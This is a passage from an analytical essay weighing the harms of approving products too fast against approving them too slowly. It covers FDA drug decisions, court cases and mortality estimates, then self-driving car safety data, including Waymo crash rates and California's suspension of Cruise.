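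The approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm led to more criticism of individual officials. In November 2020 the FDA's outside advisers voted almost unanimously that the evidence did not show the drug worked. But the agency approved it in June 2021 because it removed a protein called amyloid from the brain. In the trials, about a third of patients on the high dose had developed brain swelling, usually without serious symptoms. Three of the advisers resigned in protest.

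Woodcock, by then acting commissioner, asked the department's inspector general to investigate her staff's contacts with the maker, Biogen. Two House committees reported in December 2022 that the review had been full of irregularities. Billy Dunn, who led the office that reviewed the drug and had worked unusually closely with the company, stayed until early 2023. Medicare had sharply restricted payment for Aduhelm, few patients received it, and Biogen discontinued it in 2024.

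These sanctions are severe by the standards of most government offices but milder than critics suggest, since the officials who led the agency through Vioxx and Aduhelm kept their jobs for months or years afterwards. The clearest penalty was public exposure, which could matter as much as dismissal to an official who hopes to work later for a university, a company or another administration.

### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

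Sarepta also makes Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's center for vaccines and gene therapies, overruled his staff to approve it in 2023 and to extend it to more patients in 2024. In 2025 two teenagers who had received it died of liver failure. That July the FDA, where Vinay Prasad had replaced Marks, asked Sarepta to stop all shipments. The agency soon allowed treatment to resume for boys who could still walk.

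Prasad resigned at the end of the month. Patients' families had protested against the halt, and conservative commentators had attacked him for restricting treatments and for political remarks he had made years earlier. His resignation is perhaps the clearest case of an FDA official losing a post after withholding a product, even though the product had apparently killed identifiable patients. But the political remarks make it impossible to say how much the Elevidys decision contributed, and the sanction was light because he returned in less than two weeks.

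In the same month, the FDA also rejected a melanoma treatment from Replimune and a Duchenne cell therapy from Capricor, angering patients and investors. The office that reviews such products became a "battleground" over how flexible the agency should be (Gardner, 2026, *Top FDA gene and cell therapy regulator to step down*). Its head, Vijay Kumar, left in mid-2026 during this dispute, but the timing alone does not show that his departure was a sanction for delay.

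George Tidmarsh's case does not fit either side of the critics' claim, because it is not simply about approving a drug too soon or too late. He resigned as head of the drug center in 2025, after three months, amid allegations that he had solicited a bribe and used his office to pursue a personal vendetta. In October 2026 he sued. According to BioCentury's *Former CDER Director Tidmarsh says Prasad orchestrated ouster*, he alleges that Prasad solicited false accusations against him, and he accuses an investor and a drug company, Aurinia, of defamation. No court has yet decided who is right.

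By September 2026 the FDA's leadership had been turning over for almost two years (Jensen, 2026, *FDA gains 'continuity' as Mikhail, Davis named permanent CBER, CDER leaders*). On 1 December the agency again had an acting commissioner, Sara Brenner, and some analysts expected it to go without a permanent one for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). When officials leave this often, and for reasons that mix policy with personal and party quarrels, their colleagues may learn little about which error to avoid. They may learn only that it is dangerous to attract attention, which an official can do either by approving a drug or by holding it back.

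### Reputation and several audiences

Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power* (2010), offers the main alternative to the simple claim. He argues that officials protect the agency's reputation with several audiences, including companies, doctors, scientists, patients and Congress. Some of these audiences want good results for patients, while others want expert science, fair procedure or a visible commitment to protecting people. Much of the agency's power comes from its reputation, because companies are more likely to comply, and doctors to trust a label, if they think the FDA is competent.

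Carpenter agrees with the critics that a visibly harmful drug can damage officials badly, but he disagrees that delay is safe for them. An agency that keeps a promising drug from dying patients can look callous or incompetent if organised patients, journalists or specialist doctors draw attention to the delay. The pressure to approve should therefore vary by disease, as it did in his analysis of review times.

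Unlike the simple claim, his account explains the speed of AIDS approvals and the success of the Duchenne families. It also explains why reviewers' refusals in 1974 protected managers from Congress but caused them trouble with doctors and companies. The simple claim still describes many decisions well, especially where patients are not organised.

The reputation account's weakness is that it can explain either decision after the fact. If the FDA approves a drug, one can say that patients were the audience that mattered, and if it refuses, that scientists were. Carpenter partly avoids this problem by measuring the strength of patient groups and media coverage separately from the agency's decisions. But his results cannot show whether the faster reviews were too fast or the slower ones too slow. A regulator who cared only about health might also speed up the review of a drug for a disease that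 had attracted attention because it was deadly and had no treatment.

### Delay and approval in court

Courts treat the two errors differently too. The law gives the FDA 180 days to act on an application for a new drug, and in 1974 Schmidt reported that 13 reviews were overdue, half as many as a year earlier. A company whose review is overdue can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows judges to order an agency to take action it has "unreasonably delayed". In a 1984 case about telephone companies, the federal appeals court in Washington listed what judges should consider. For example, delay is less tolerable when human health is at stake, but judges should also consider what other work the agency would have to neglect to act sooner.

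Barr Laboratories lost on the second consideration in 1991. The generic drug maker had asked the same court to enforce the 180-day limit on its applications. The judges agreed that the FDA was breaking the law. They still refused to issue an order, because the delay came from a shortage of reviewers and moving Barr to the front of the queue would only have pushed other companies back.

Suits over delay succeed more often when the agency seems to have acted in bad faith. In 2009 a federal judge in New York found that political pressure had distorted the FDA's handling of Plan B, and in 2013 he ordered the agency to allow sales of emergency contraceptives without a prescription or an age limit. The officials responsible paid no damages. A company can also appeal to a court when the FDA formally refuses its drug, but the agency usually sends a letter listing deficiencies instead of a formal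 refusal. Most companies find it more practical to supply new data than to sue the people who will judge their next product.

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution in Texas and Oklahoma had asked the FDA to prevent the states from using drugs for lethal injection without approval for that purpose, and the agency declined. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, because the agency has to choose how to spend its resources. They can review it if Congress has set clear rules for the agency to follow. The ruling protects officials who let a product stay in use. It is sometimes taken to mean that courts will not review FDA delay, but the delays that critics complain about are failures to approve.

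People injured by a product can sometimes recover money from the government. Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when he caught polio from an oral vaccine in 1979. His family sued, alleging that one federal agency had licensed the vaccine without the required test data and that the FDA had released a batch that failed its own standards. The government relied on a rule that protects it from lawsuits over policy judgments. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), because an official has no judgment to exercise where a regulation specifies exactly what the official must do.

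This exposes the government to claims for a harmful release only if officials broke a specific rule, which gives agencies a reason to care about procedure. A patient harmed by delay would have a much harder case, because they would have to show that the law required approval by a certain date and that the drug would have worked. The families of patients who died can seldom show either.

Abigail Burroughs died of cancer in 2001, aged 21, after failing to get two experimental drugs that the FDA later approved. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance, which argued in court that terminally ill patients have a constitutional right to drugs that have passed the first stage of human testing. Two of three appeals judges agreed in 2006, but the full court reversed them the next year by eight votes to two. It found no such right in the country's history and left the balance between risk and access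 to Congress. In 2018 Congress passed the Right to Try Act, which lets such patients ask a company for an experimental drug without the FDA's permission, although the company can refuse.

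## Estimates of the harm from slow and from fast drug approval

To balance the dangers of new drugs against patients' access to them, Congress needs some idea of how many people are harmed when drugs are approved too quickly and how many when they are approved too slowly. Since the early 1970s, researchers have tried to estimate these numbers by comparing the United States with other countries, comparing the years before and after a change in the law, and multiplying the lives a drug saves each year by the length of its delay.

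### Comparisons with other countries

William Wardell found that British doctors could prescribe more new drugs than American ones. One was nitrazepam, a relatively safe sleeping pill that British patients could get for about five years while Americans could not. According to Henninger, Wardell estimated that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from less safe sedatives as a result. The estimate is right only if most users of those sedatives would have switched to nitrazepam. Some of the deaths may also have been suicides, and those people might have found another method.

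Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, cites government auditors who found in 1980 that regulators in four out of five foreign countries approved drugs 6 to 18 months faster than the FDA. Researchers at Tufts University found a much larger gap. Of 46 drugs that the FDA approved in 1985 and 1986, 72 percent had already been on sale abroad, for an average of 5.5 years. If foreign reviews were only 6 to 18 months shorter, slow review probably explains less than a third of that gap. The rest must come from earlier stages, such as the trials that American law required, or from companies' decisions about which country to enter first.

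The Tufts sample also included only drugs that the FDA eventually approved, so it left out harmful drugs that were sold only in other countries. Practolol, a heart drug, went on sale in Britain in 1969. Doctors discovered its side effects only after some 250,000 patient-years of use, and about 1,000 people made claims over them. Practolol's maker never applied to sell it in the United States. A full comparison would count avoiding such drugs as a benefit of waiting.

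### The fall in new drugs after 1962

Companies introduced about 43 new drugs a year in the decade before the 1962 amendments and about 16 a year in the decade after. Sam Peltzman estimated how many they would have introduced under the old law, using a method that Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas describe in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to build a statistical model that predicted the number of new drugs from measures of demand, such as prescriptions and spending on doctors. He then applied the model to the years after 1962 and attributed the whole shortfall from its predictions to the amendments.

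Peltzman put the cost to consumers at $350 to $450 million and the benefit at about $100 million. His rougher estimates added $200 million in costs from delays to especially effective drugs and less than $50 million in benefits from avoided injuries, bringing the total costs to about four times the benefits.

Grabowski and colleagues object that the model omits supply, so its estimate of the law's effect includes the effects of anything else that made drugs harder to develop after 1962. Scientists may have already made the easiest discoveries in the 1950s. Better toxicology gave companies more tests to run, and thalidomide made doctors and companies wary of new drugs. The economist Stanley Lebergott told senators that fewer new drugs would have appeared even if the FDA's entire staff had stopped working for a couple of years.

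The decline also began some months before the amendments took effect, and Alexander Schmidt told the Senate that England, France and Germany were approving fewer new drugs too. Critics of the FDA reply that the American decline was much sharper. Comparing the United States with Britain, as Grabowski and colleagues do, removes the effect of any cause that affected both countries. But it could hide part of the law's effect, because British companies had less reason to develop drugs once the American market became harder to enter.

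Peltzman was probably wrong to blame the law for the whole decline, but other evidence points to a large effect. Steven Wiggins, who used only data from the 1970s, estimated that regulation had reduced the number of new drugs by 60 percent.

Schmidt also argued that the missing drugs were not worth having. He said in 1974 that the number of truly important new drugs had been fairly stable for 22 years. Peltzman had already checked whether new drugs worked, using the ratings of three groups of experts, and found that less than 10 percent were ineffective, both before 1962 and after it. Sales also suggest that useful drugs were lost. Drugs introduced from 1957 to 1961 accounted for 20 percent of prescription drug sales at the end of that period, while those introduced from 1967 to 1971 accounted for only 5.5 percent. The share should have fallen much less if companies had merely stopped introducing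 drugs that nobody needed. But Gieringer, who largely agrees with Peltzman, doubts that sales are a good measure of health, since worthless patent medicines once sold very well.

### Deaths from delay and injuries avoided

Gieringer used mortality statistics and the opinions of medical experts to estimate how far new drugs had lowered American death rates between 1950 and 1977. He put the reduction at 50 to 102 deaths a year per 100,000 people, mostly through better treatment of high blood pressure and prevention of strokes.

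In a country of about 200 million people, the lower figure means that drugs were preventing 100,000 deaths a year by 1977. If every drug had arrived a year later, 100,000 more people would have died over the 27 years, or about 37,000 per decade. The higher figure gives 76,000 per decade. Leaving out tuberculosis, for which the main drugs came before 1950, reduces the lower estimate to 32,000. The FDA was taking 8 to 19 months to approve important drugs, so Gieringer estimated that delay caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths per decade.

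To estimate the benefits of caution, he listed the drug accidents since 1950 that killed or disabled at least 100 people worldwide. If the United States had suffered such casualties at the rate of other developed countries, it would have had about 1,000 more deaths and 8,000 more disabling injuries over 30 years. He generously put the FDA's benefit at 5,000 casualties avoided per decade, or 10,000 in the worst case. Even then, he estimated that delay killed at least twice as many people as the FDA's caution protected.

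Gieringer used different baselines for the FDA's harms and benefits. He blamed the FDA for the whole time it took to approve a drug, but credited it only with being safer than foreign regulators, who also took time. This mistake matters little, because counting only the extra American delay, which auditors put at 6 to 18 months, still gives 16,000 to 114,000 lives lost per decade. A more serious problem is that the FDA approved most of the lifesaving drugs in his calculation before 1962, when it was quick, so he had to assume that later drugs would save lives at the same rate.

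His list of accidents also leaves out harms that nobody noticed, such as a small increase in heart attacks, and harms that never happened because a trial showed the drug was dangerous. About 90 percent of drugs that enter human trials are never approved, according to *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020). Some of those unapproved drugs would have hurt patients if companies had been free to sell them, and the people who were spared are as hard to identify as the victims of delay.

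### One death toll under different assumptions

In November 1981 the FDA approved timolol, a beta blocker, for preventing second heart attacks. Seven months earlier, a published trial had suggested that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. At those rates, the seven-month delay led to about 4,000 to 5,800 deaths. But Wardell said that there had been evidence for this use of beta blockers since 1974, so Gieringer also calculated the deaths from a seven-year delay, at between 45,000 and 70,000.

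Henninger describes a nine-year delay, from 1967, when beta blockers were available in Europe, to 1976, and a benefit of at least 10,000 lives a year. Multiplying the two would give 90,000 deaths. But if the evidence for this use dates only from 1974, European doctors had no good reason to prescribe the drugs for it in 1967, and most of those lives could not have been saved anywhere.

A more careful toll would be

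deaths = *L* × *T* × *u* × (1 − *a*),

where *L* is the number of lives the drug could save each year if every suitable patient took it, and *T* is the delay in years. The share of suitable patients who would actually have taken it is *u*, and *a* is the share of those who could get an equally good substitute. Gieringer's 70,000 assumes that *u* is 1 and *a* is 0.

Neither assumption is realistic. In the early 1960s, years after the first drugs for high blood pressure, only 12 percent of Americans with the condition had it under control. The figure reached 45 percent only after a public campaign in the 1970s. Propranolol had been on the American market since 1968, so doctors could legally prescribe it after a heart attack, although many were reluctant to use a drug for an unapproved purpose. The table uses the two blood pressure figures for uptake, and its figure of a quarter for patients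 who would have had propranolol instead is a guess.

| Start of the delay | Uptake | Patients with a substitute | Deaths, at 10,000 lives a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 100% | None | 70,000 |
| 1974 | 45% | None | 31,500 |
| 1974 | 45% | 25% | 23,600 |
| 1974 | 12% | 25% | 6,300 |
| 1981 trial | 12% | 25% | 500 |

The choice of starting date matters most. Counting from 1974 assumes that the FDA should have acted on early evidence, which looks better now than it did then because the later trial confirmed it. Other drugs with promising early results turned out not to work. Even so, 500 deaths is far more than the 11 American deaths that Gieringer attributes to Oraflex, the arthritis drug that led to a congressional report. The critics are probably right that delay did more harm in this case than the approval of Oraflex did, but 70,000 is closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate.

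### Faster reviews after 1992

The user-fee law of 1992 allows a better test because it changed the speed of review without changing the formal standards for approval. The FDA promised, in return for fees from companies, to review most applications within 12 months, later 10, or within six months for drugs that offered a major advance. It could meet a deadline by approving the drug or by sending the company a list of deficiencies.

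Viscusi and Zeckhauser report that the median time to approval fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003 for standard drugs, and from 14 to about 6 for priority drugs. The share of new American drugs approved first in the United States rose from 28 percent before the law to 40 percent in the mid-1990s, and to 50 percent after Congress passed further reforms in 1997. By 2012, Nicholas Downing and colleagues found no clear American lag.

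Not all of this was due to the law. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) found that review times were already falling by about 2 percent a year before 1992. It estimates that the law accelerated the decline by 6 to 7 percent a year at first, and by 3 to 4 percent after Congress renewed it. Companies may also have started applying to the FDA first because they could predict when it would answer.

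Philipson and colleagues then compared the benefits of speed with its possible harms. They used 662 approvals from 1979 to 2002 to estimate how much later each drug would have reached patients without the law, and used sales to value the time gained. The gain to companies and patients together was $18 to $31 billion. At $100,000 per year of life, this equals 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. To estimate the greatest possible harm, they assumed that the law was responsible for every dangerous drug that companies submitted under it and later withdrew, and that none of these drugs had done any good. Under these assumptions, the loss was about 56,000 life-years.

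The gain appears to be at least three times the loss, but the life-years gained were converted from sales figures using an assumed dollar value for a year of life. At $300,000, the highest value Philipson and colleagues considered, the gain is only about 60,000 to 103,000 life-years, and its lower end barely exceeds the loss. Philipson and Sun report the same narrow margin in dollars, with a gain of $18 to $31 billion and a loss of at most $5.6 to $16.6 billion.

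The estimate of harm is also seriously flawed because it relied on reports that doctors, patients and companies chose to send to the FDA. Those reports attributed only about 1,350 deaths to Vioxx. David Graham, the FDA scientist who testified about the drug, and his colleagues compared patients of a large Californian health plan who took Vioxx with others who took similar painkillers. Applied to the whole country, their results implied 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks, about 44 percent of them fatal.

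If each person who died lost 16 years of life, Vioxx alone took at least 620,000 life-years, twice the largest estimate of what the law gained. Sandra Kweder, another FDA official, objected that the estimate of deaths came from a model with many assumptions. The FDA might also have approved Vioxx without any deadlines, in which case the law was not to blame. But if the harm from one widely used drug can outweigh the benefits of hundreds of others, an estimate based on a decade of approvals depends heavily on whether that decade included such a drug.

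### Deadlines and safety

Vioxx was one of several drugs that left the market after the FDA approved them at its deadline. *News Briefs* also lists the painkiller Bextra, the diabetes drug Rezulin and the cholesterol drug Baycol. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of whether drugs approved at the deadline were generally more dangerous. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?*, they found that after 1992 the FDA was 2.7 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before its deadline as in the two months after. Approvals did not follow this pattern in the previous four decades.

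The FDA found mistakes in the study's data, and Carpenter corrected them while pointing out mistakes in the agency's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected data, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received the FDA's most serious warning or left the market, compared with 5 percent of 226 other drugs. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. Reclassifying four or five of them would weaken the result considerably. Cohen and colleagues also cite two later papers that challenge it.

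Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn tested whether some drugs were approved close to the deadline because they were difficult and took longer to review. They found that drugs approved near a deadline were no more likely to be the first of their kind or to have gone before outside advisers.

Their finding supports the critics' claim that officials respond to blame, although in this case they responded by approving drugs. A deadline makes delay visible because anyone can check whether the FDA has met it. No law requires the agency to meet its deadlines, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine that the main consequence of missing one is criticism from investors, financial analysts and patient groups. Such criticism lowers the official's release threshold, as the AIDS protests did.

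Cohen and colleagues found similar haste where there was no formal deadline. About 15 percent of American approvals between 1980 and 2016 came in December, compared with the 8 percent or so expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea. Drugs approved at these times had more reported hospitalisations and deaths than other drugs for the same diseases. Cohen and colleagues think that officials hurry to finish pending work, and that they favour approval because the number of approvals is visible at once, while side effects may take years to appear. The FDA often mentions its number of approvals when it asks Congress for money.

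They estimate that the rush causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. But they could not measure how many patients benefited from getting these drugs sooner. If the FDA is usually too cautious, hurried approvals might do more good than harm, although being less careful only in December would still make no sense.

Waiting can also protect patients by letting people in other countries discover a drug's dangers first. Mary Olson studied 381 drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2004 and, according to Viscusi and Zeckhauser, found fewer adverse reactions to drugs that had long been on sale abroad and to those with a long FDA review. Americans lose some of this protection when their country approves a drug first. But Olson also found fewer reactions to drugs that companies launched first in the United States, so being first does not seem to have been especially dangerous.

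Accelerated approval relies on early signs of benefit, so it carries a different risk, which is that the drug may do nothing useful. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature births. A larger trial found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. In 2024 Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval more than five years earlier. Later trials had shown a clinical benefit for 43 percent of them. For the others, many patients had accepted side effects for an unconfirmed benefit, though these approvals were not necessarily harmful, since some trials were unfinished or had measured the wrong outcome.

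The current version of the user-fee law runs until September 2027. Its targets are still 10 months for standard reviews and six for priority ones, with about two extra months for entirely new drugs. In June 2025 the FDA announced a voucher program, promising a decision in one or two months to selected companies whose products serve national priorities. That same month it missed its deadline for sebetralstat, a treatment for a rare swelling disorder, and blamed its workload. It approved the drug a few weeks later. Reviews that once took two or three years now usually take less than one, so most of a patient's wait for a new drug comes before the company applies.

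### Too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others

In a typical trial, the FDA accepts up to a 2.5 percent chance that a useless drug will appear to work. A higher limit lets more useless drugs through but rejects fewer effective ones. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) calculates what this limit should be for 25 deadly diseases.

They measured the cost of rejecting a good drug by the severity of the disease, which they defined as

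(deaths + years lived with disability)/(deaths + people with the disease).

The result lies between 0 for a harmless condition and 1 for one that quickly kills everyone who has it. The paper put the harm of approving a useless drug at 0.07 for every disease, based on the same kind of data about the side effects of medical treatment. It assumed that half of the drugs in trials work. It then looked for the trial size and limit that together would do the least expected harm, including harm to patients who wait while the trial recruits more people.

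| Disease | Severity | Best limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Breast cancer | 0.05 | 1.4% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The usual limit was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for the other five. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), a later version of the study, gives similar ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. The costs correspond to *H* and *B* in the release threshold, so society should release a drug for pancreatic cancer if the chance that it works is above 0.07/(0.07 + 0.71), or 9 percent. For prostate cancer the threshold is 58 percent.

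The results depend heavily on how many of the tested drugs work. If only one in eleven worked, the calculation for pancreatic cancer would be the same as for a disease one-tenth as severe, and the best limit would fall from about 28 percent to about 4 or 5 percent. That assumption would be too pessimistic for most drugs in their final trial, but perhaps not for pancreatic cancer drugs, most of which have failed. The severity figures are also averages. Most people with breast cancer respond to existing treatments, but a drug for women with advanced disease would deserve a looser limit than 1.4 percent.

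The FDA also usually asks for two successful trials. A useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing one, but only about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing both. When the agency requires two, its standard is stricter than the best limit even for prostate cancer.

Fear of blame is not needed to explain a uniform limit. Montazerhodjat and Lo trace it to quality control in manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does far less harm than denying a dying patient a good drug. In January 2026 the FDA issued guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence and can account for the harm errors cause. According to the blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), the first approach the guidance proposes still adjusts the trial to meet a fixed rate of false approvals.

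### The vaccines of 2020

The FDA authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Mulligan (2022), in *Peltzman Revisited*, concludes that this speed had unprecedented net benefits because the vaccines improved health and changed the course of the wider economy. A month of delay does more harm in a pandemic than for most diseases, since vaccines can also protect people who have not taken them and allow businesses and schools to reopen.

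Mulligan adds that many patients use unsafe or ineffective treatments outside the FDA's control until it approves something better. A dangerous substitute increases the harm from delay, because patients suffer from the substitute and lose the benefit of the new drug. The timolol calculation involved a good substitute, which reduced the harm.

The Covid-19 vaccines are a poor guide to how quickly the FDA could approve other drugs. Governments paid for production before the trials had finished, and companies could recruit tens of thousands of volunteers quickly. Infections were so common that the trials produced clear results within months. A trial of a drug for a slowly progressing disease would take years even if the FDA reviewed the results in a day.

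### Damage to trust in other medicines

A harmful release might also make people distrust medicines that work. This would give a regulator a good reason to worry more about releasing a bad drug than about delaying a good one, even if the good drug would save as many people as the bad one would kill directly. Suppose a bad drug kills 100 people, and the news leads 10,000 others to stop taking a different medicine that would have saved 1 in 100 of them. The release then causes 200 deaths. If a good drug would have saved 100 lives, society's release threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

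Gieringer concedes that long reviews may give people confidence in drugs, so that more patients take them soon after approval, but he thinks this cannot justify delays caused by inefficiency.

Public trust in medicines has often survived a disaster. In 1955 a faulty batch of polio vaccine from Cutter Laboratories gave 204 people polio and killed 11, but vaccination continued, and by 1960 the American death rate from polio was close to zero. Lebergott expected doctors to be warier of all new drugs after thalidomide. Yet average annual sales per new drug were $1.7 million for drugs introduced between 1957 and 1961, and $2.7 million for those introduced in the next five years. Companies were introducing fewer drugs by then, perhaps better ones, so the increase does not prove that doctors were as trusting as before, but it gives no sign that they turned away from new drugs in general.

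The Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine provides more direct evidence. On 13 April 2021 federal health agencies recommended pausing its use because six women, out of nearly seven million people vaccinated, had developed a rare and dangerous type of blood clot. The agencies lifted the pause ten days later. In a poll that month by KFF, a health research organisation, 46 percent of adults were confident this vaccine was safe, compared with 69 percent for each of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. Most people therefore seem to have distinguished between the vaccines. But about a fifth of unvaccinated adults said the news had changed their minds about vaccination in some way, and some of them had become less willing to take any COVID-19 vaccine.

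Daily vaccinations began to fall in the same week, and critics blamed the pause. The timing is weak evidence, because about half of American adults had already had at least one dose, including most of those keenest to get it. The poll can't separate the effect of the clots from that of the pause, because people learned about both together. If the clots damaged trust, the case supports caution before release, but if the pause did, the agencies' caution discouraged people from getting vaccinated.

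Any loss of trust would probably matter most for vaccines, because healthy people can easily refuse them and may judge one vaccine by another. It should matter much less for a cancer drug, since patients with no other treatment are unlikely to refuse it because an unrelated painkiller caused heart attacks.

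## Self-driving cars, where deaths on both sides can be estimated

Harmful release and harmful delay of self-driving cars both lead to extra crashes. Police and companies record many crashes, and researchers know roughly how far people drive, so researchers can measure the harm from both errors in crashes. The software that drives these cars is also an AI system that the public already uses.

### The projected cost of waiting

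Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compared two policies. One allows self-driving cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver, and the other waits until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Leaving aside changes in how much people drive, the number of lives saved in a given year is roughly

*D* × *a* × *e*,

where *D* is the number of road deaths without self-driving cars, *a* is the share of miles that the cars drive, and *e* is how much safer they are. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. With that toll, cars that are 10 percent safer and drive 10 percent of the miles would save 370 lives a year. Cars that are 90 percent safer and drive 80 percent of the miles would save about 26,600. An early start therefore saves few lives at first, and matters mainly because it brings the later years forward.

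RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two scenarios. In one, cars that are 10 percent safer go on sale in 2020, are about 90 percent safer by 2035, and drive 80 percent of all miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators wait until 2040 for cars that are nearly perfect. People adopt these faster, in 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

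Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios. Introducing the cars early saved more lives in the short term in most of them. Waiting never saved more in the long term, though it could do about as well if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible. These were projections from chosen assumptions, and RAND says the model does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. Kalra's husband ran a company developing self-driving vehicles, though RAND says he had no influence on the work.

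Over a distance in which human drivers would kill 100 people, cars that are 10 percent safer would kill 90, many of whom would have survived with human drivers. In Viscusi and Zeckhauser's formula, only someone with a *w* above 1.11 would reject these cars. A person who insists on cars that are 75 percent safer acts as if *w* were 4, and one who insists on 90 percent acts as if it were 10, unless they expect waiting to produce better cars.

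### Crash rates since then

Nobody could buy a self-driving car in 2020. That year Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix, which it later extended to other cities. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That is less than 0.01 percent of the miles Americans drive in a year.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles, sorts crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer of these collisions with injuries than human drivers would have had (95 percent confidence interval, 87 to 99 percent). Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, so an outside check matters.

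The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, analyzed about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Companies have to report scrapes that a human driver would ignore, so the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars. The table shows the study's rates, as Collision Repair Mag gives them, and Waymo's own figures to June 2026.

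| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Any injury (Waymo) | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Any airbag deployed (Waymo) | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The IIHS study included only 64 crashes, so allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60 to 76 percent. It also found 81 percent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The results varied by city, from 76 percent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix to 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

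The 95 percent reduction in serious crashes comes from comparing about three crashes by self-driving cars with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere between 85 and 99 percent. No comparable figure exists for deaths alone. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over 271 million miles, too few for a firm comparison.

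Some of the human figures are also estimates, because Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32 percent of injury crashes. Without adjusting for those unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so Waymo's advantage over a sober driver in a new car would be smaller. None of the cities has much snow, and Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on roads the company has already mapped.

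These results weaken one part of RAND's argument and strengthen another. Kalra and Groves doubted that cars could become much safer without widespread use, but Waymo's did. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which Waymo's cars had 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers after only 7.1 million miles. Regulators therefore had less reason to allow mediocre cars on the road so that the technology could improve. But a city that keeps out today's cars is delaying a product that is already safer than human drivers, at least on ordinary city streets in mild weather.

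### The suspension of Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars with immediate effect. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave no end date. One reason for the suspension was the attempt to pull over, which showed that the cars might respond dangerously after hitting someone. The other, which KQED also reported, was that Cruise had not disclosed the full details. The DMV found that company representatives did not mention the attempt to pull over when they met its officials the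 day after the crash.

The DMV was therefore blaming Cruise for more than a crash, and nobody can tell how it would have treated a company that disclosed everything. It did not suspend Waymo's permits, which suggests it was not reacting to driverless cars in general. Cruise's chief executive resigned within a month, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

Officials who had favoured release also came under pressure. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, had allowed Cruise and Waymo to expand across San Francisco over the city's objections. In *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023), the San Francisco City Attorney cited the suspension in urging the commission to reverse that approval. No commissioner appears to have lost their post over the approval.

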